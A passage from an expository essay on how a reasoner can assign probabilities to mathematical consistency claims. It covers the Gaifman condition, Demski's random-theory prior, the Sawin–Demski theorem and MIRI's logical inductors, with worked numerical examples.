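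P(for all *x*, φ(*x*)) = lim P(φ(0) and φ(1) and … and φ(*n*)) as *n* goes to infinity.

Coherence guarantees only that the left side is no larger than the right. The difference is the weight of the models in which φ holds for every ordinary number 0, 1, 2, … but fails for some other element. The Gaifman condition makes this difference zero.

Let φ(*n*) be Con_n(T). If T is consistent, every conjunction on the right has probability 1, so the limit is 1 and so is P(Con(T)). If T is inconsistent, P(Con(T)) is 0. Either way, the search still doesn't change the reasoner's confidence, because the reasoner was already certain whether T is consistent.

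The same holds for every other sentence of arithmetic. A sentence without "for all" or "there exists" can be checked by computation, and P gives it probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. If P does the same for each instance φ(0), φ(1) and so on, the condition gives "for all *x*, φ(*x*)" probability 1 if all the instances are true and 0 if any is false. "There exists" works the same way, because it means "not for all … not". Repeating the argument covers sentences with any number of these phrases. So, as Gaifman and Snir note, P gives every true sentence of pure arithmetic probability 1 and every false one 0. A reasoner with these probabilities already knows whether Goldbach's conjecture is true and whether there are infinitely many twin primes.

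No program can compute these probabilities, and no formula in the language of arithmetic can define them. The second fact follows from a theorem that Alfred Tarski published in the 1930s. Suppose that some formula True(*x*) held of exactly the code numbers of true arithmetical sentences. Gödel's method of numbering sentences would then yield a sentence L that is true exactly if True does not hold of L's own number. L would therefore be true exactly if it were not true, so no such formula can exist. But if a formula defined P, then "P(*x*) = 1" would hold of exactly the code numbers of true arithmetical sentences.

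This isn't a problem for Gaifman and Snir, who study learning about the empirical world and can take mathematics as given. They call a probability definable if a formula of arithmetic defines its values on simple empirical sentences such as "tosses 1 and 2 land heads and toss 3 lands tails". These values determine the probability of every other sentence, and a program can compute them for ordinary models of coin tossing.

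Gaifman and Snir also point out that if a probability assignment gives a consistent sentence probability 0, no evidence can raise that probability. They call such assignments dogmatic. They proved that avoiding dogmatism about wider classes of sentences requires probabilities that are harder to define.

### Positive probability for every possibility

Hutter and colleagues looked for a prior that was not dogmatic about anything. They started from the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot's principle that an event singled out in advance will not happen if its probability is zero. If a sentence is true in at least one model, it seems possible, so a cautious reasoner should give it a positive probability.

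This requirement conflicts with the Gaifman condition. If PA is consistent, "PA is inconsistent" is true in the model M, so the cautious reasoner should give it some probability, but the Gaifman condition gives it probability 0. Hutter and colleagues give a smaller example in a language that names only one object, *a*. The sentence "*a* has property *p*, but something else does not" is true in many structures, and in all of them the object without *p* has no name. The general form of the Gaifman condition takes its limit over named objects only, so it gives this sentence probability 0.

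Hutter and colleagues therefore weaken the requirement. They call a model separating if any two nameable functions or properties that differ also differ at some object with a name. This sense of the word is unrelated to the separation of worlds by evidence. In a separating model, a general claim that fails must fail for something that the reasoner can name. They now require positive probability only for sentences that are true in some separating model, and they prove that this requirement is compatible with the Gaifman condition.

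Their construction lists all the sentences that have a separating model, chooses one such model for each, and gives the model for the *i*-th sentence a weight of 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)). These weights (1/2, 1/6, 1/12, ...) add up to 1. Every sentence on the list has positive probability because its own model has positive weight, and the Gaifman condition holds because every model given weight is separating. This proves that such a probability assignment exists but gives no usable method for computing it, since no program can decide which sentences belong on the list.

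Together the two requirements are exactly what a reasoner needs to learn general claims from their instances. Conditioning on the first instances gives

P(for all *x*, φ(*x*) | φ(0) and … and φ(*n*)) = P(for all *x*, φ(*x*)) / P(φ(0) and … and φ(*n*)).

The fraction tends to 1 only if the general claim has a positive probability and the denominator converges to that probability. The weaker requirement ensures that the probability is positive, and the Gaifman condition ensures that the denominator converges to it.

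None of this helps with consistency, though. PA has names only for the ordinary numbers, so no separating model of PA makes "PA is inconsistent" true. If every model with weight satisfies PA, Con(PA) therefore has probability 1 from the start. The reasoner can instead learn about a property that the axioms leave open, such as how a series of coin tosses comes out.

The result also depends on which objects the language can name. Many formal languages have a symbol for "the *x* such that …". In the structure where everything but one extra element has B, "the *x* such that *x* lacks B" would name that element. The element would then count as one of the instances in the Gaifman condition, which would no longer exclude the structure. Hutter and colleagues leave this symbol out of their logic, and write that they don't know how else to avoid the problem.

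### Reasoners with limited resources

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking questioned the demand for omniscience itself. The usual defence of coherence is that someone who gives a theorem a probability of 0.8 will accept a suitable bet against it, and that bet loses in every logically possible world. Hacking replied that a person who hasn't proved the theorem can't see that the bet is a sure loss, and that what matters is what is possible as far as the person knows. On this view a theorem can have any probability until the person proves it and conditions on the proof as new information.

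Daniel Garber developed the idea in 1983 to solve a puzzle about scientific evidence. Einstein's general theory of relativity gained support in 1915 because it explained a slow drift in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known about the drift for decades, so its probability was already 1, and conditioning on it could not change the theory's probability. Garber argues in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience* that the new evidence was the discovery that the theory logically implied the drift.

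Garber first considers a rule for people who prove that a hypothesis *h* implies some evidence *e*. Instead of conditioning on the proof, they would set P(*e* | *h*) to 1 and adjust their other probabilities to fit. But the rule doesn't determine whether P(*h*) rises, falls or stays the same. If *e* was already certain, P(*e* | *h*) was already 1, so the proof would change nothing.

Garber's own solution treats "*h* implies *e*" as a single sentence whose internal structure plays no part in the calculation. Its probability can then lie strictly between 0 and 1, and the person can condition on it. Most sentences would lose their structure in this way, so the solution gives up the ideal of a scientific robot with one language for all of science. Garber compares the alternative to a hand-held calculator, into which people enter only the sentences relevant to the problem. Coherence then constrains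 only the logical relations that the calculation includes.

The search for contradictions fits this scheme. We include the sentences Con(T) and Con_n(T) for the relevant values of *n*, along with the fact that Con(T) implies each Con_n(T). If Con_n(T) has a probability of 0.8 before the search, learning that it is true multiplies the credence in Con(T) by 1/0.8, or 1.25. The updating rule from the beginning, with its detection probability *d*, is therefore legitimate again.

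In 2004 Gaifman took up the problem for arithmetic, where the earlier framework with Snir had left no uncertainty. Gaifman proposed that probabilities should be coherent over a limited set of sentences, relative to the deductions the reasoner can make. The probabilities may have to change as the reasoner considers more sentences and proves more connections between them.

The freedom that makes learning possible also means that Hacking's and Garber's rules don't determine whether Con_n(T) should start at 0.8 or at 0.99. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), who designed logical inductors to learn such values over time, raise this objection to approaches like Hacking's.

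### A contradiction that no search can find

Suppose a reasoner with limited resources gives credence 0.5 to a theory T being consistent and 0.4 to T having a contradiction of some ordinary finite length. It gives the remaining 0.1 to the possibility that "T is inconsistent" is true even though no finite contradiction exists, as in the model M.

A search now clears ever longer proofs. Let *f* be the fraction of the 0.4 that lies on contradictions longer than anything checked so far. Bayes' theorem gives a credence in Con(T) of

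0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4*f* + 0.1).

At the start *f* is 1, and the credence is 0.5. As *f* goes to 0, the credence rises towards a limit of 0.5/0.6, or about 0.833. If the reasoner had instead put all 0.5 of its doubt on finite contradictions, spread over lengths in the same proportions, its credence would approach 1.

| Share of finite contradictions still possible (*f*) | Credence with 0.1 on an unfindable contradiction | Credence without it |
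|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1/2 | 0.625 | 0.667 |
| 1/4 | 0.714 | 0.800 |
| 1/8 | 0.769 | 0.889 |
| 1/40 | 0.820 | 0.976 |
| 0 (limit) | 0.833 | 1 |

The search also raises the probability of the unfindable contradiction from 0.1 towards 0.1/0.6, or about 0.167, because every bounded check would come out clean if that contradiction existed. The odds between consistency and the unfindable contradiction stay at 5 to 1 throughout. In the updating rule, the detection probability *d* can never exceed 0.8, since only 0.4 of the 0.5 probability that the reasoner gives to inconsistency is for contradictions that a search could find.

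A coherent reasoner who is certain of PA can't start from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If T is consistent, such a reasoner gives finite contradictions no probability, so the same 5-to-1 odds would put its credence in T's consistency at 0.833 from the beginning. The limited reasoner only approaches 0.833 as its search continues forever without finding a contradiction.

In a comment on Yuan's article, the philosopher David Corfield gives an example with nearly the same arithmetic. Someone is 50% sure of a formula they worked out for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off. A friend points out that when the height is zero, the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. Corfield puts the chance that the formula is wrong but still passes this test at 0.1, so the credence rises to 0.5/0.6, again about 83%. The person can easily reduce the remaining doubt by trying another special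 case, whereas no test that anyone could run would reveal the unfindable contradiction.

### Whether to keep the last 0.1

On the definition of consistency used so far, the last case should have probability 0, not 0.1, because a contradiction is a finite proof and a theory without a finite contradiction is therefore consistent. The 0.4 reflects the reasoner's inability to finish a very long computation, but limited computing power doesn't justify the 0.1, since anyone can see from the definition that the case is impossible. If a person only wants to know whether anyone could ever write down a contradiction in T, the 0.1 counts toward the answer no, so their credence that there is no such contradiction starts at 0.6 and tends to 1.

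A defender of the 0.1 can answer that the definition relies on the word "finite", whose meaning first-order axioms can't fix, because any first-order axioms true of the ordinary numbers also have nonstandard models. A reasoner that understands numbers only through its axioms has no grounds for excluding those models. To exclude them, it would have to adopt something like the Gaifman condition, which refers to infinitely many instances at once.

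This defence seems right for a reasoner that has only axioms. It is less convincing for people, who explain what a proof is before they write down any axioms, and who rely on that understanding when they say what a formal system is. A person who seriously doubted the meaning of "finite" would have trouble saying what PA is, let alone whether it is consistent.

The worry about dogmatism is also only a weak reason to keep the 0.1. Giving a sentence probability 0 is bad for learning when evidence might have supported the sentence. But no search can shift the odds between consistency and an unfindable contradiction, so a reasoner who keeps the 0.1 is left with a doubt it can't investigate.

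In practice the choice may matter less than how the reasoner spreads its doubt over finite lengths. Suppose it moves the 0.1 to contradictions with more than 10^100 symbols. An endless search that found nothing would eventually rule these out, so the credence would tend to 1 in principle. But no computer could store such a proof, so a search that writes out proofs would keep the credence at or below 0.833, as before. Progress would need an indirect argument that such a contradiction exists or doesn't, like the one that refuted the Mertens conjecture without producing a counterexample.

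The online proposal *Non-axiomatic math reasoning with naive Bayes* describes a reasoner that does not use the 0.1. It treats the axioms of PA as hypotheses about the integers and tests them on instances. If PA is consistent, the reasoner's confidence in Con(PA) approaches 1 through "ever-stronger corroborations", without a proof. However, no computable function can estimate how long the reasoner will take to get near the truth.

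Programs that compute their probabilities also have a more specific limitation, which Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced the result. Suppose a program keeps revising its probabilities, and its probability for every true Π1 sentence tends to 1. Then, under some further plausible conditions, there are true Π2 sentences whose probabilities tend to values arbitrarily close to 0. The twin prime conjecture has the form of a Π2 sentence. If there were no such sentences, a program could tell true Π2 sentences from false ones by tracking where the probabilities settle. No program can do that, even if it may change its answer any finite number of times before settling on one.

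## Demski's random theories

Hutter and colleagues proved that suitable probabilities for mathematical sentences exist but gave no usable way to compute them. In the same year, Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* described a prior that a computer can approximate step by step, mostly by searching for contradictions. A failed search can therefore change a probability in Demski's scheme, unlike in Gaifman's.

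### Building a theory at random

The process starts with an empty list, or with a list of axioms such as those of PA. It then draws random sentences from a formal language, with shorter sentences more likely. In *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, a note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, Hahn makes the chance of drawing a sentence proportional to 2^−length, so each extra symbol halves it. The process adds a sentence to the list if it is consistent with everything already there, and discards it otherwise. The drawing never stops, and P(A) is the chance that the sentence A is ever added to the list.

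These probabilities are coherent. A provable sentence never conflicts with a consistent list, so the process adds it when it first draws it, which eventually happens with probability 1. For any other sentence A, if the list comes to imply A or not-A, the process can add only the implied one. If the list allows both, the process adds whichever it draws first and can no longer add the other. Each run therefore decides every sentence after finitely many draws, and the infinite list is a complete theory.

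Suppose a toy language has only four sentences, C, B, not-C and not-B, where C is Con(T) for some theory T and B is Con_n(T) for one large *n*. Suppose also that B is one symbol longer than C and that "not" adds a symbol, so the chances of drawing C, not-C, B and not-B are 4/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 1/9. Because C implies B, the first draw decides whether C gets in unless that draw is B.

| First sentence drawn | Chance | Chance that C gets in | Contribution to P(C) |
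|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4/9 | 1 | 12/27 |
| not-C | 2/9 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2/9 | 2/3 | 4/27 |
| not-B | 1/9 | 0 | 0 |

After B, the process can still accept either C or not-C, and C is twice as likely to come up first. After not-B, it has to reject C. The total is P(C) = 16/27, or about 0.593. The same method gives P(B) = 22/27.

### Searching for a limited time

Running the process exactly requires determining at every draw whether the enlarged list is consistent, which no program can do in general. The exact process therefore needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any given program will halt.

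Demski replaces the oracle with a time-limited search for contradictions. To estimate P(A), the computer runs many rounds, each with a new list. After drawing each sentence, it searches the list for a contradiction for time *t* and removes the newest sentence if it finds one. The round ends when A or not-A is on the list, and *t* increases before the next round. Demski proved that the fraction of rounds ending with A tends to P(A). Every contradiction can be found in finite time, so the chance of missing one shrinks towards 0 as *t* increases, while the chance of drawing a consistent list does not shrink.

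Nobody can calculate in general how close such an estimate is. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues explain in *Inductive Coherence* (2016) that no computable distribution is coherent, and that a computable bound on the remaining error would make Demski's distribution computable.

In the toy language, a failed search can raise the estimate for C. With a very small *t*, the computer detects only that a sentence contradicts its own negation, so C is excluded only if not-C is drawn first, and its estimate is 2/3. With more time, the computer finds that C also contradicts not-B. The estimate falls to 16/27, because drawing not-B first now excludes C too. With much more time, the computer checks every proof in T of at most *n* symbols and finds no contradiction. This refutes not-B, so the computer rejects not-B at every draw, and the estimate for C rises back to 2/3.

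The failed search raises the credence in consistency, but in this small example it only restores what C lost when the computer identified C as testable. A richer language has many more sentences that bear on C, and there is no reason to expect the loss and the gain to cancel exactly.

*The Two-Update Problem: Monotonicity* proves a more general result about the exact process: adding consequences of a sentence to the starting axioms never lowers the sentence's probability. For example, Con_n(T) is a consequence of Con(T). If two runs have identical draws but one starts with Con_n(T) as an extra axiom, that run accepts Con(T) whenever the other does. This is because a run that accepts Con(T) without the extra axiom also accepts Con_n(T) eventually, so starting with Con_n(T) would have changed none of its decisions.

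But if the starting axioms include those of PA, the exact process already rejects the negation of every true Con_n(T). The extra axiom therefore changes nothing, just as the search changed nothing for Gaifman's coherent reasoners.

### Why doubt about Con(PA) survives

Suppose PA is consistent and the process starts with its axioms. Con(PA) is then true and compatible with the axioms. By Gödel's second theorem, the false sentence "PA is inconsistent" is also compatible with them. The process would accept either sentence if it came up first, so both have a positive probability. Hahn gives 2^−length as a lower bound on the probability of any sentence that the axioms don't refute.

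This doubt survives because a computer that combines PA with "PA is inconsistent" will never find a contradiction, however long it looks, so it never has a reason to remove the second sentence. Searching PA itself without finding a contradiction rules out sentences like "PA has a contradiction of at most 1,000 symbols", but not the general claim that PA is inconsistent. Demski acknowledges that a universal claim never reaches probability 1, however many of its instances turn out to be true, and describes this as undesirable in some cases.

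The previous section assumed, for the sake of argument, a probability of 0.1 for an unfindable contradiction. In Demski's prior, that probability depends on notation. C ends up at 2/3 in the toy language because "not" adds one symbol. If the designer had made "T is inconsistent" the shorter sentence, and so swapped the weights of C and not-C, C would have ended up at 1/3 after the same search.

Hahn describes another effect of favouring short sentences, which Paul Christiano had pointed out. Let φ(1), φ(2), … be unrelated claims, and suppose we learn that exactly 90% of the first 10^100 are true. We would expect the prior to give each of these a probability of about 0.9, but it gives φ(7) a probability of about 0.5. This is because the process draws claims about simple numbers early, and it makes early claims true or false with equal probability. It has to make the remaining claims true only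 after it has used up the allowed 10% of falsehoods. This would be a serious defect in a reasoner that tried to learn from the history of mathematics. Even if it knew that 90% of a large class of theories were consistent, it could still give a simply described theory in that class only an even chance of being consistent.

### Adding a sentence and updating on it

A reasoner with Demski's prior can update in two ways after learning that B is true. It can add B to the starting axioms and run the process again, or it can keep the original probabilities and condition on B by Bayes' theorem. In the toy language, adding B to the axioms gives C a probability of 2/3, or about 0.667. Conditioning on B gives C a probability of (16/27)/(22/27) = 8/11, or about 0.727.

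The results differ because of the runs that accepted not-B, which make up 5/27 of the total. Conditioning deletes them. Adding the axiom keeps them but makes them ignore not-B, after which some accept C and others accept not-C. (All of the deleted runs had accepted not-C, so deleting them favours C more.)

When a computer proves B, Demski's approximation responds as if B were a new axiom. A weaker computer that hasn't proved B might read it in a reliable table and condition on it. In the toy example, the weaker computer gives C a higher probability, 0.727 against 0.667 for the stronger one, although it did less work and has no information that the stronger one lacks. Christiano described a similar "paradox of ignorance", in which a powerful reasoner has already proved the small cases of a conjecture and so can no longer learn from them by conditioning.

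*The Two-Update Problem, Part 2* shows that one possible way to avoid this, starting with a reasoner that knows no logic and having it condition on every proof, fails in its simplest version. In that version, every sentence starts with probability 1/2, independently of the others. A proof that A implies "A or X", where the reasoner has not yet considered "A or X", halves the odds on A. A proof that "A and X" implies A doubles them. There are infinitely many proofs of each sort, so the probability of A can settle only at 0 or 1. If A is undecidable, the order of the proofs can determine which, so someone who chooses the order could push the reasoner towards either answer.

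### Drawing programs instead of sentences

In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues modify the process to draw computer programs, again favouring short ones. Each program prints a finite or infinite list of sentences. The process accepts the whole list if it is consistent with the sentences already accepted, and otherwise accepts none of it.

A short program can print all of PA's infinitely many axioms, so the new version can give positive probability to PA as a whole without assuming it at the start. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* calls this its key advance over Demski's original. But another short program prints the axioms of PA along with "PA is inconsistent", so the doubt about Con(PA) remains here too.

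The estimates do better on bounded consistency. Suppose a fast program can generate a sequence of provable sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues construct an approximation whose estimate for the *n*-th sentence at stage *n* tends to 1, even if the proofs become far too long to find by then. If T is consistent, one such sequence states that T has no contradiction within 10 symbols, within 10^10, within 10^(10^10), and so on. The estimates for these statements therefore approach 1 without the approximation examining all the proofs they cover.

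The choice between adding results as axioms and updating on them matters more when programs are drawn at random. *Modified Demski Prior Problem* considers predictions about a biased coin. Suppose the coin lands heads 90% of the time, and we add the first 100 results as axioms. A program that guesses every toss at random with the right frequencies has less than one chance in 10^14 of matching a record with 90 heads, so the process nearly always rejects its list. A program that prints only a guess about toss 101 can't conflict with the record. As the record grows, programs like this dominate the prediction for the next toss, and their guesses needn't reflect the record.

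Conditioning avoids the problem because a program doesn't benefit from leaving tosses unpredicted. If one program makes no predictions about the first 100 tosses, the process fills them in from other programs, and conditioning deletes the runs in which those programs are wrong. But a computer's own checks of Con_n(T) work like added axioms, and this prior learns badly from added axioms, so it also learns badly from failed searches for contradictions.

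*The Two-Update Problem, Part 3* proposes programs that must give a verdict on every sentence but may revise each verdict a limited number of times. A reasoner could then condition directly on logical facts, and no program could go untested by withholding a verdict. The proposal leaves open whether a computer could approximate the resulting probabilities.

### The Sawin–Demski theorem

Sawin and Demski's theorem shows that there is a drawback to any prior that removes the remaining doubt by letting the probability of Con(T) tend to 1 whenever T is consistent, though such a prior would naturally seem better.

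Consider a program that keeps revising its probabilities, and write P_n(A) for its estimate of A at stage *n*. Assume three things:

- For every sentence A, the estimates P_n(A) tend to a limit P(A).
- If PA proves that two sentences can't both be true, their limits add up to at most 1.
- Every true Π1 sentence has limit 1.

Now pick a small number ε, say 0.01. By Gödel's method of self-reference, there is a sentence φ that PA proves equivalent to

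for every *m* there is an *n* > *m* such that P_n(φ) < 0.01.

So φ is true exactly when the program's estimate of φ falls below 1% at infinitely many stages. It is a Π2 sentence because a computer can check any stage by running the program.

Suppose φ is false. Then after some stage *m*, the estimate of φ never falls below 0.01. Let ψ be the sentence "at every stage after *m*, the estimate of φ is at least 0.01". This is a true Π1 sentence, so by the third assumption its estimates tend to 1. PA proves that ψ and φ can't both be true, so by the second assumption the estimates of φ tend to 0. But this is impossible if they stay at 0.01 or above, so φ is true.

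Since φ is true, the program's estimates of its probability fall below 0.01 infinitely often. The estimates also converge, so their limit is at most 0.01, even though φ is true. The same proof works for any smaller ε, and according to the abstract MIRI published, some of these sentences are short.

The proof is simple enough to carry out in PA, but the program can't use it to correct the probability it assigns to φ. PA proves that if the three assumptions hold of the program, φ is true. If the program's limiting probabilities are fully coherent, they therefore can't be higher for the three assumptions together than for φ, which has at most 0.01. Repeating the argument with ever smaller values of ε shows that a fully coherent program that meets all three assumptions gives probability 0 to meeting them all.

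### Which assumption to give up

The theorem still applies if we want endless failed searches to give certainty only about consistency, because every Π1 sentence is equivalent to a consistency claim. A consistent theory with basic arithmetic proves no false Π1 sentence, so if we add Goldbach's conjecture to a few basic axioms of arithmetic, the resulting theory is consistent exactly if the conjecture is true. A coherent reasoner that becomes certain of Con(T) for every consistent T therefore becomes certain of every true Π1 sentence.

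A reasoner can easily be certain that a single theory such as ZFC is consistent, by taking Con(ZFC) as an axiom and giving it probability 1 from the start. But then the search for contradictions adds nothing to its confidence. The theorem applies to general rules for becoming certain of a theory's consistency from an endless search that finds no contradiction.

One option is to give up computing the probabilities, even approximately. Hutter and colleagues' prior satisfies the Gaifman condition but, as *Logical Induction* notes, has no computable approximation, so it is unsuitable for anyone who needs to run a search. A program could instead let some of its Π2 estimates fluctuate forever, or give up coherence between Π1 and Π2 sentences, but then its probabilities would be hard to use together.

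Someone who cares only about contradictions seems better off having no opinions about Π2 sentences. One possible rule gives a Π1 sentence probability 1 − 1/(*n* + 1) after *n* successful checks and 0 as soon as a check fails. Its estimates tend to 1 for every true Π1 sentence and to 0 for every false one. A computer can easily follow the rule, and it does not apply to φ.

This rule is easy to construct, which is a reason not to expect much from certainty in the limit. After checks up to 10^16, the rule would have given the false Mertens conjecture a probability of about 1 − 10^−16. A rule that replaced 1/(*n* + 1) with something that shrinks more slowly would be more cautious and would still converge to the truth in every case. So convergence doesn't determine how much confidence a finite search deserves.

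*Logical Induction* describes a reasoner whose estimates are computable and coherent in the limit, and which keeps a positive probability on every sentence that the axioms don't refute. But like Demski's prior, it doesn't become certain of every true Π1 sentence. If PA is consistent, such a reasoner starting from the axioms of PA will never become certain of Con(PA), however long it searches.

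## Logical inductors

A logical inductor never becomes certain that PA is consistent, but it does become confident that searches of any given length will find no contradiction. Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI devised this kind of reasoner in the 2016 paper *Logical Induction*. The reasoner's probabilities act as prices in a market where no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits.

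### A market in sentences

Each day the reasoner sets a price for shares in every sentence and has to buy or sell at that price. A share is worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.7.

A separate program, the deductive process, outputs theorems. In the standard example, by day *n* it has output every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most *n* symbols. The results of searches for contradictions reach the market in this way because, if PA is consistent, "no proof of at most 1,000 symbols ends in a contradiction" is a theorem of PA.

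The traders are programs too. On day *n*, a trader has time polynomial in *n* to compute a strategy, which determines how many shares it buys or sells at each possible set of prices.

We value a trader's holdings in each plausible world. A plausible world on day *n* labels sentences true or false in a way that agrees with the theorems the deductive process has produced so far and with the rules for "and", "or" and "not". It can conflict with theorems that the process hasn't yet produced. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, has a lower limit but no upper limit. A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

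Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, a trader buys one share every day, and the deductive process doesn't output this theorem until day 20. By day 19, the trader has spent $9.50, and its shares are worthless in some plausible worlds. On day 20, those worlds are no longer plausible, so the trader's 20 shares, which cost $10, are worth $20. It gains another 50 cents every day after that. Its net worth never falls below −$9.50 and grows without limit, so it exploits the market.

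A trader can also exploit the market using sentences that PA neither proves nor refutes. Suppose a share of Con(PA) always costs 20 cents and a share of its negation 30 cents. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in each plausible world, so a trader that buys one share of each every day gains 50 cents a day, without having to estimate whether PA is consistent.

### Setting the prices

The traders react to each day's prices, so whoever sets the prices has to anticipate their reactions. This can be impossible if a trader's behaviour changes abruptly at some price. For example, a trader could buy the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents" whenever its price is below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, which would profit at every price. *Logical Induction* avoids this by requiring trades to vary continuously with prices. A trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must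 then make no trade at some price in between.

The algorithm lists all polynomial-time traders, limits their budgets and combines them into one large trader, giving less weight to traders further down the list. As Oscar Cunningham explains in a comment on Yuan's article, if any efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too. On day *n* the algorithm therefore looks for prices at which the combined trader would gain at most 2^−*n* dollars in any world. Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, according to which every continuous map from a cube to itself leaves some point unmoved. Over all days, the combined trader then gains less than $1 in total, so neither it nor any trader on the list exploits the market.

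The algorithm finds these prices by trying one set after another, so it is computable but far too slow to use. *Logical Induction* presents it as a theoretical model of good reasoning, not a practical tool.

### Why the price of bounded consistency rises

A list of sentences is efficient if a program can write down the *n*-th sentence in time polynomial in *n*. If every sentence on an efficient list is a theorem, then the price of the *n*-th sentence on day *n* tends to $1, even if the deductive process does not prove these sentences until much later.

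To see why, suppose the day-*n* price of the *n*-th sentence fell below 90 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy one share on such a day, wait until the deductive process output the theorem, and then buy another share the next time the price was below 90 cents. It would gain at least 10 cents each time and never have more than $1 at risk, so it would exploit the market.

The main result about consistency is a special case. Let *f* be any computable function, such as *f*(*n*) = 10^(10^*n*), and let Con_*f*(*n*)(PA) be the sentence "PA has no contradiction of at most *f*(*n*) symbols". If PA is consistent, it proves this sentence for every *n*. The sentence is also quick to write down, because it can contain the definition of *f* and the number *n* instead of the value of *f*(*n*). So its price on day *n* tends to $1 as *n* grows.

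By day *n* the deductive process has covered only proofs of up to *n* symbols, but the market comes to assign a high probability that much longer searches will also find no contradiction. The evidence comes from earlier searches. Whenever the deductive process confirms that there is no contradiction up to some length, traders that bet on this outcome gain money and traders that bet against it lose money.

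The result extends to theories stronger than PA. PA cannot prove Con(ZFC) if ZFC is consistent, but it can decide whether any particular string is a ZFC proof of a contradiction. So if ZFC is consistent, the day-*n* price of Con_*f*(*n*)(ZFC) tends to $1 even if the deductive process outputs only theorems of PA.

### Theories that nobody has refuted yet

*Logical Induction* calls these two results unimpressive on their own. A much simpler rule would achieve the same thing by pricing every theory's consistency at $1 until someone finds a contradiction. But for ZFC plus the negation of Fermat's Last Theorem, that rule would have kept the price at $1 until Wiles proved the theorem.

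A logical inductor does better when it can learn from similar theories. Suppose T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on are all inconsistent and can be listed by an efficient algorithm. Then the day-*n* price of "T_*n* is consistent" tends to 0, however long the shortest contradictions are. This follows from the result about lists of theorems, because PA can prove a theory inconsistent by checking a contradiction in it.

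For example, suppose a program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but takes an extremely long time, and PA can't prove that it always prints one of these. Let T_*n* be PA plus the axiom "on input *n*, the program prints something other than 0, 1 or 2". Running the program on input *n* refutes the new axiom, so every T_*n* is inconsistent. If there is no shortcut, the shortest proof of a contradiction in T_*n* might be about as long as a record of the whole run, and any feasible search would fail to find it. The simple rule would therefore keep trusting T_*n*. In a logical inductor, the price of T_*n*'s consistency is close to 0 for large *n*, because the earlier theories on the list have turned out to be inconsistent. The failed search in T_*n* makes little difference, since searches of that length failed in those theories too.

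Other lists mix consistent and inconsistent theories. Suppose 90% of the theories on an efficient list have no contradiction of at most *f*(*n*) symbols, where *n* is the theory's place on the list. Suppose also that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out an infinite part of the list with a different share. Then another theorem in *Logical Induction* implies that the day-*n* price of Con_*f*(*n*)(T_*n*) tends to 90 cents. By contrast, Demski's prior could give a simply described theory only an even chance in a similar situation.

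This is how we want a reasoner to learn from a track record. But the theorem requires an infinite list and sentences that PA can prove or refute, so it covers only bounded consistency. It also doesn't determine how much a record of ten or twenty theories should count.

### Machines that search forever

Similar results hold for halting. If an efficient list contains only machines that halt, the day-*n* price of "the *n*-th machine halts" tends to $1, however long they take to halt. If an efficient list contains only machines that never halt, the day-*n* price of "the *n*-th machine halts within *f*(*n*) steps" tends to 0 for every computable *f*.

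The list can also repeat a single machine, such as Stefan O'Rear's 748-state machine, which halts only if it finds a contradiction in ZF. If ZF is consistent, the price on day *n* of the claim that this machine halts within 10^(10^*n*) steps tends to 0 as *n* grows.

But PA cannot prove that O'Rear's machine runs forever, so the price of "this machine halts at some point" does not tend to 0. *Logical Induction* puts such machines in a "don't hold your breath" category, which also includes some machines that halt after a very long time. The machine that searches for a counterexample to the Mertens conjecture could once have been in this category.

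### Why the price of full consistency stays below $1

The price of every sentence in a logical inductor converges. If a price kept moving between, say, 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high. The limit is $1 for a theorem of PA and $0 for a sentence that PA refutes. If PA is consistent, it neither proves nor refutes Con(PA), and the limiting price of Con(PA) is strictly between $0 and $1.

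The price of "PA is consistent" can't tend to $1. If it did, the price of the negation, "PA is inconsistent", would tend to 0. A trader with $1 could then buy a share of the negation when its price fell to 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents, and so on, accumulating shares without limit and never spending the whole dollar. PA can't disprove "PA is inconsistent", so on every day there is a plausible world in which this sentence is true and every share is worth $1.

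| Shares bought | Total spent | Net worth if "PA is inconsistent" is true | Net worth if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | $0.50 | −$0.50 |
| 2 | $0.75 | $1.25 | −$0.75 |
| 3 | $0.875 | $2.125 | −$0.875 |
| 10 | $0.999 | $9.001 | −$0.999 |

The trader's net worth would never fall below −$1 and would have no upper limit, so the trader would exploit the market. The price of "PA is inconsistent" therefore can't tend to 0. If the trader buys shares in Con(PA) instead, the same argument shows that its price can't tend to 0 either.

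If PA is consistent, this trader never makes money. Its gains exist only in plausible worlds where "PA is inconsistent" is true, and in the long run those worlds correspond to nonstandard models. The price of Con(PA) stays below $1 because the definition of exploitation counts such gains. If the definition counted only gains that hold in every plausible world, the argument would fail.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that a reasoner that avoids extreme probabilities can easily condition on sentences it hasn't yet proved or refuted. For example, dividing the price of "A and Con(PA)" by the price of Con(PA), for every sentence A, gives the prices of a logical inductor for the stronger theory PA + Con(PA). In this new market, the price of Con(PA) tends to $1. But by Gödel's second theorem, the stronger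 theory can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so the price of Con(PA + Con(PA)) stays below $1.

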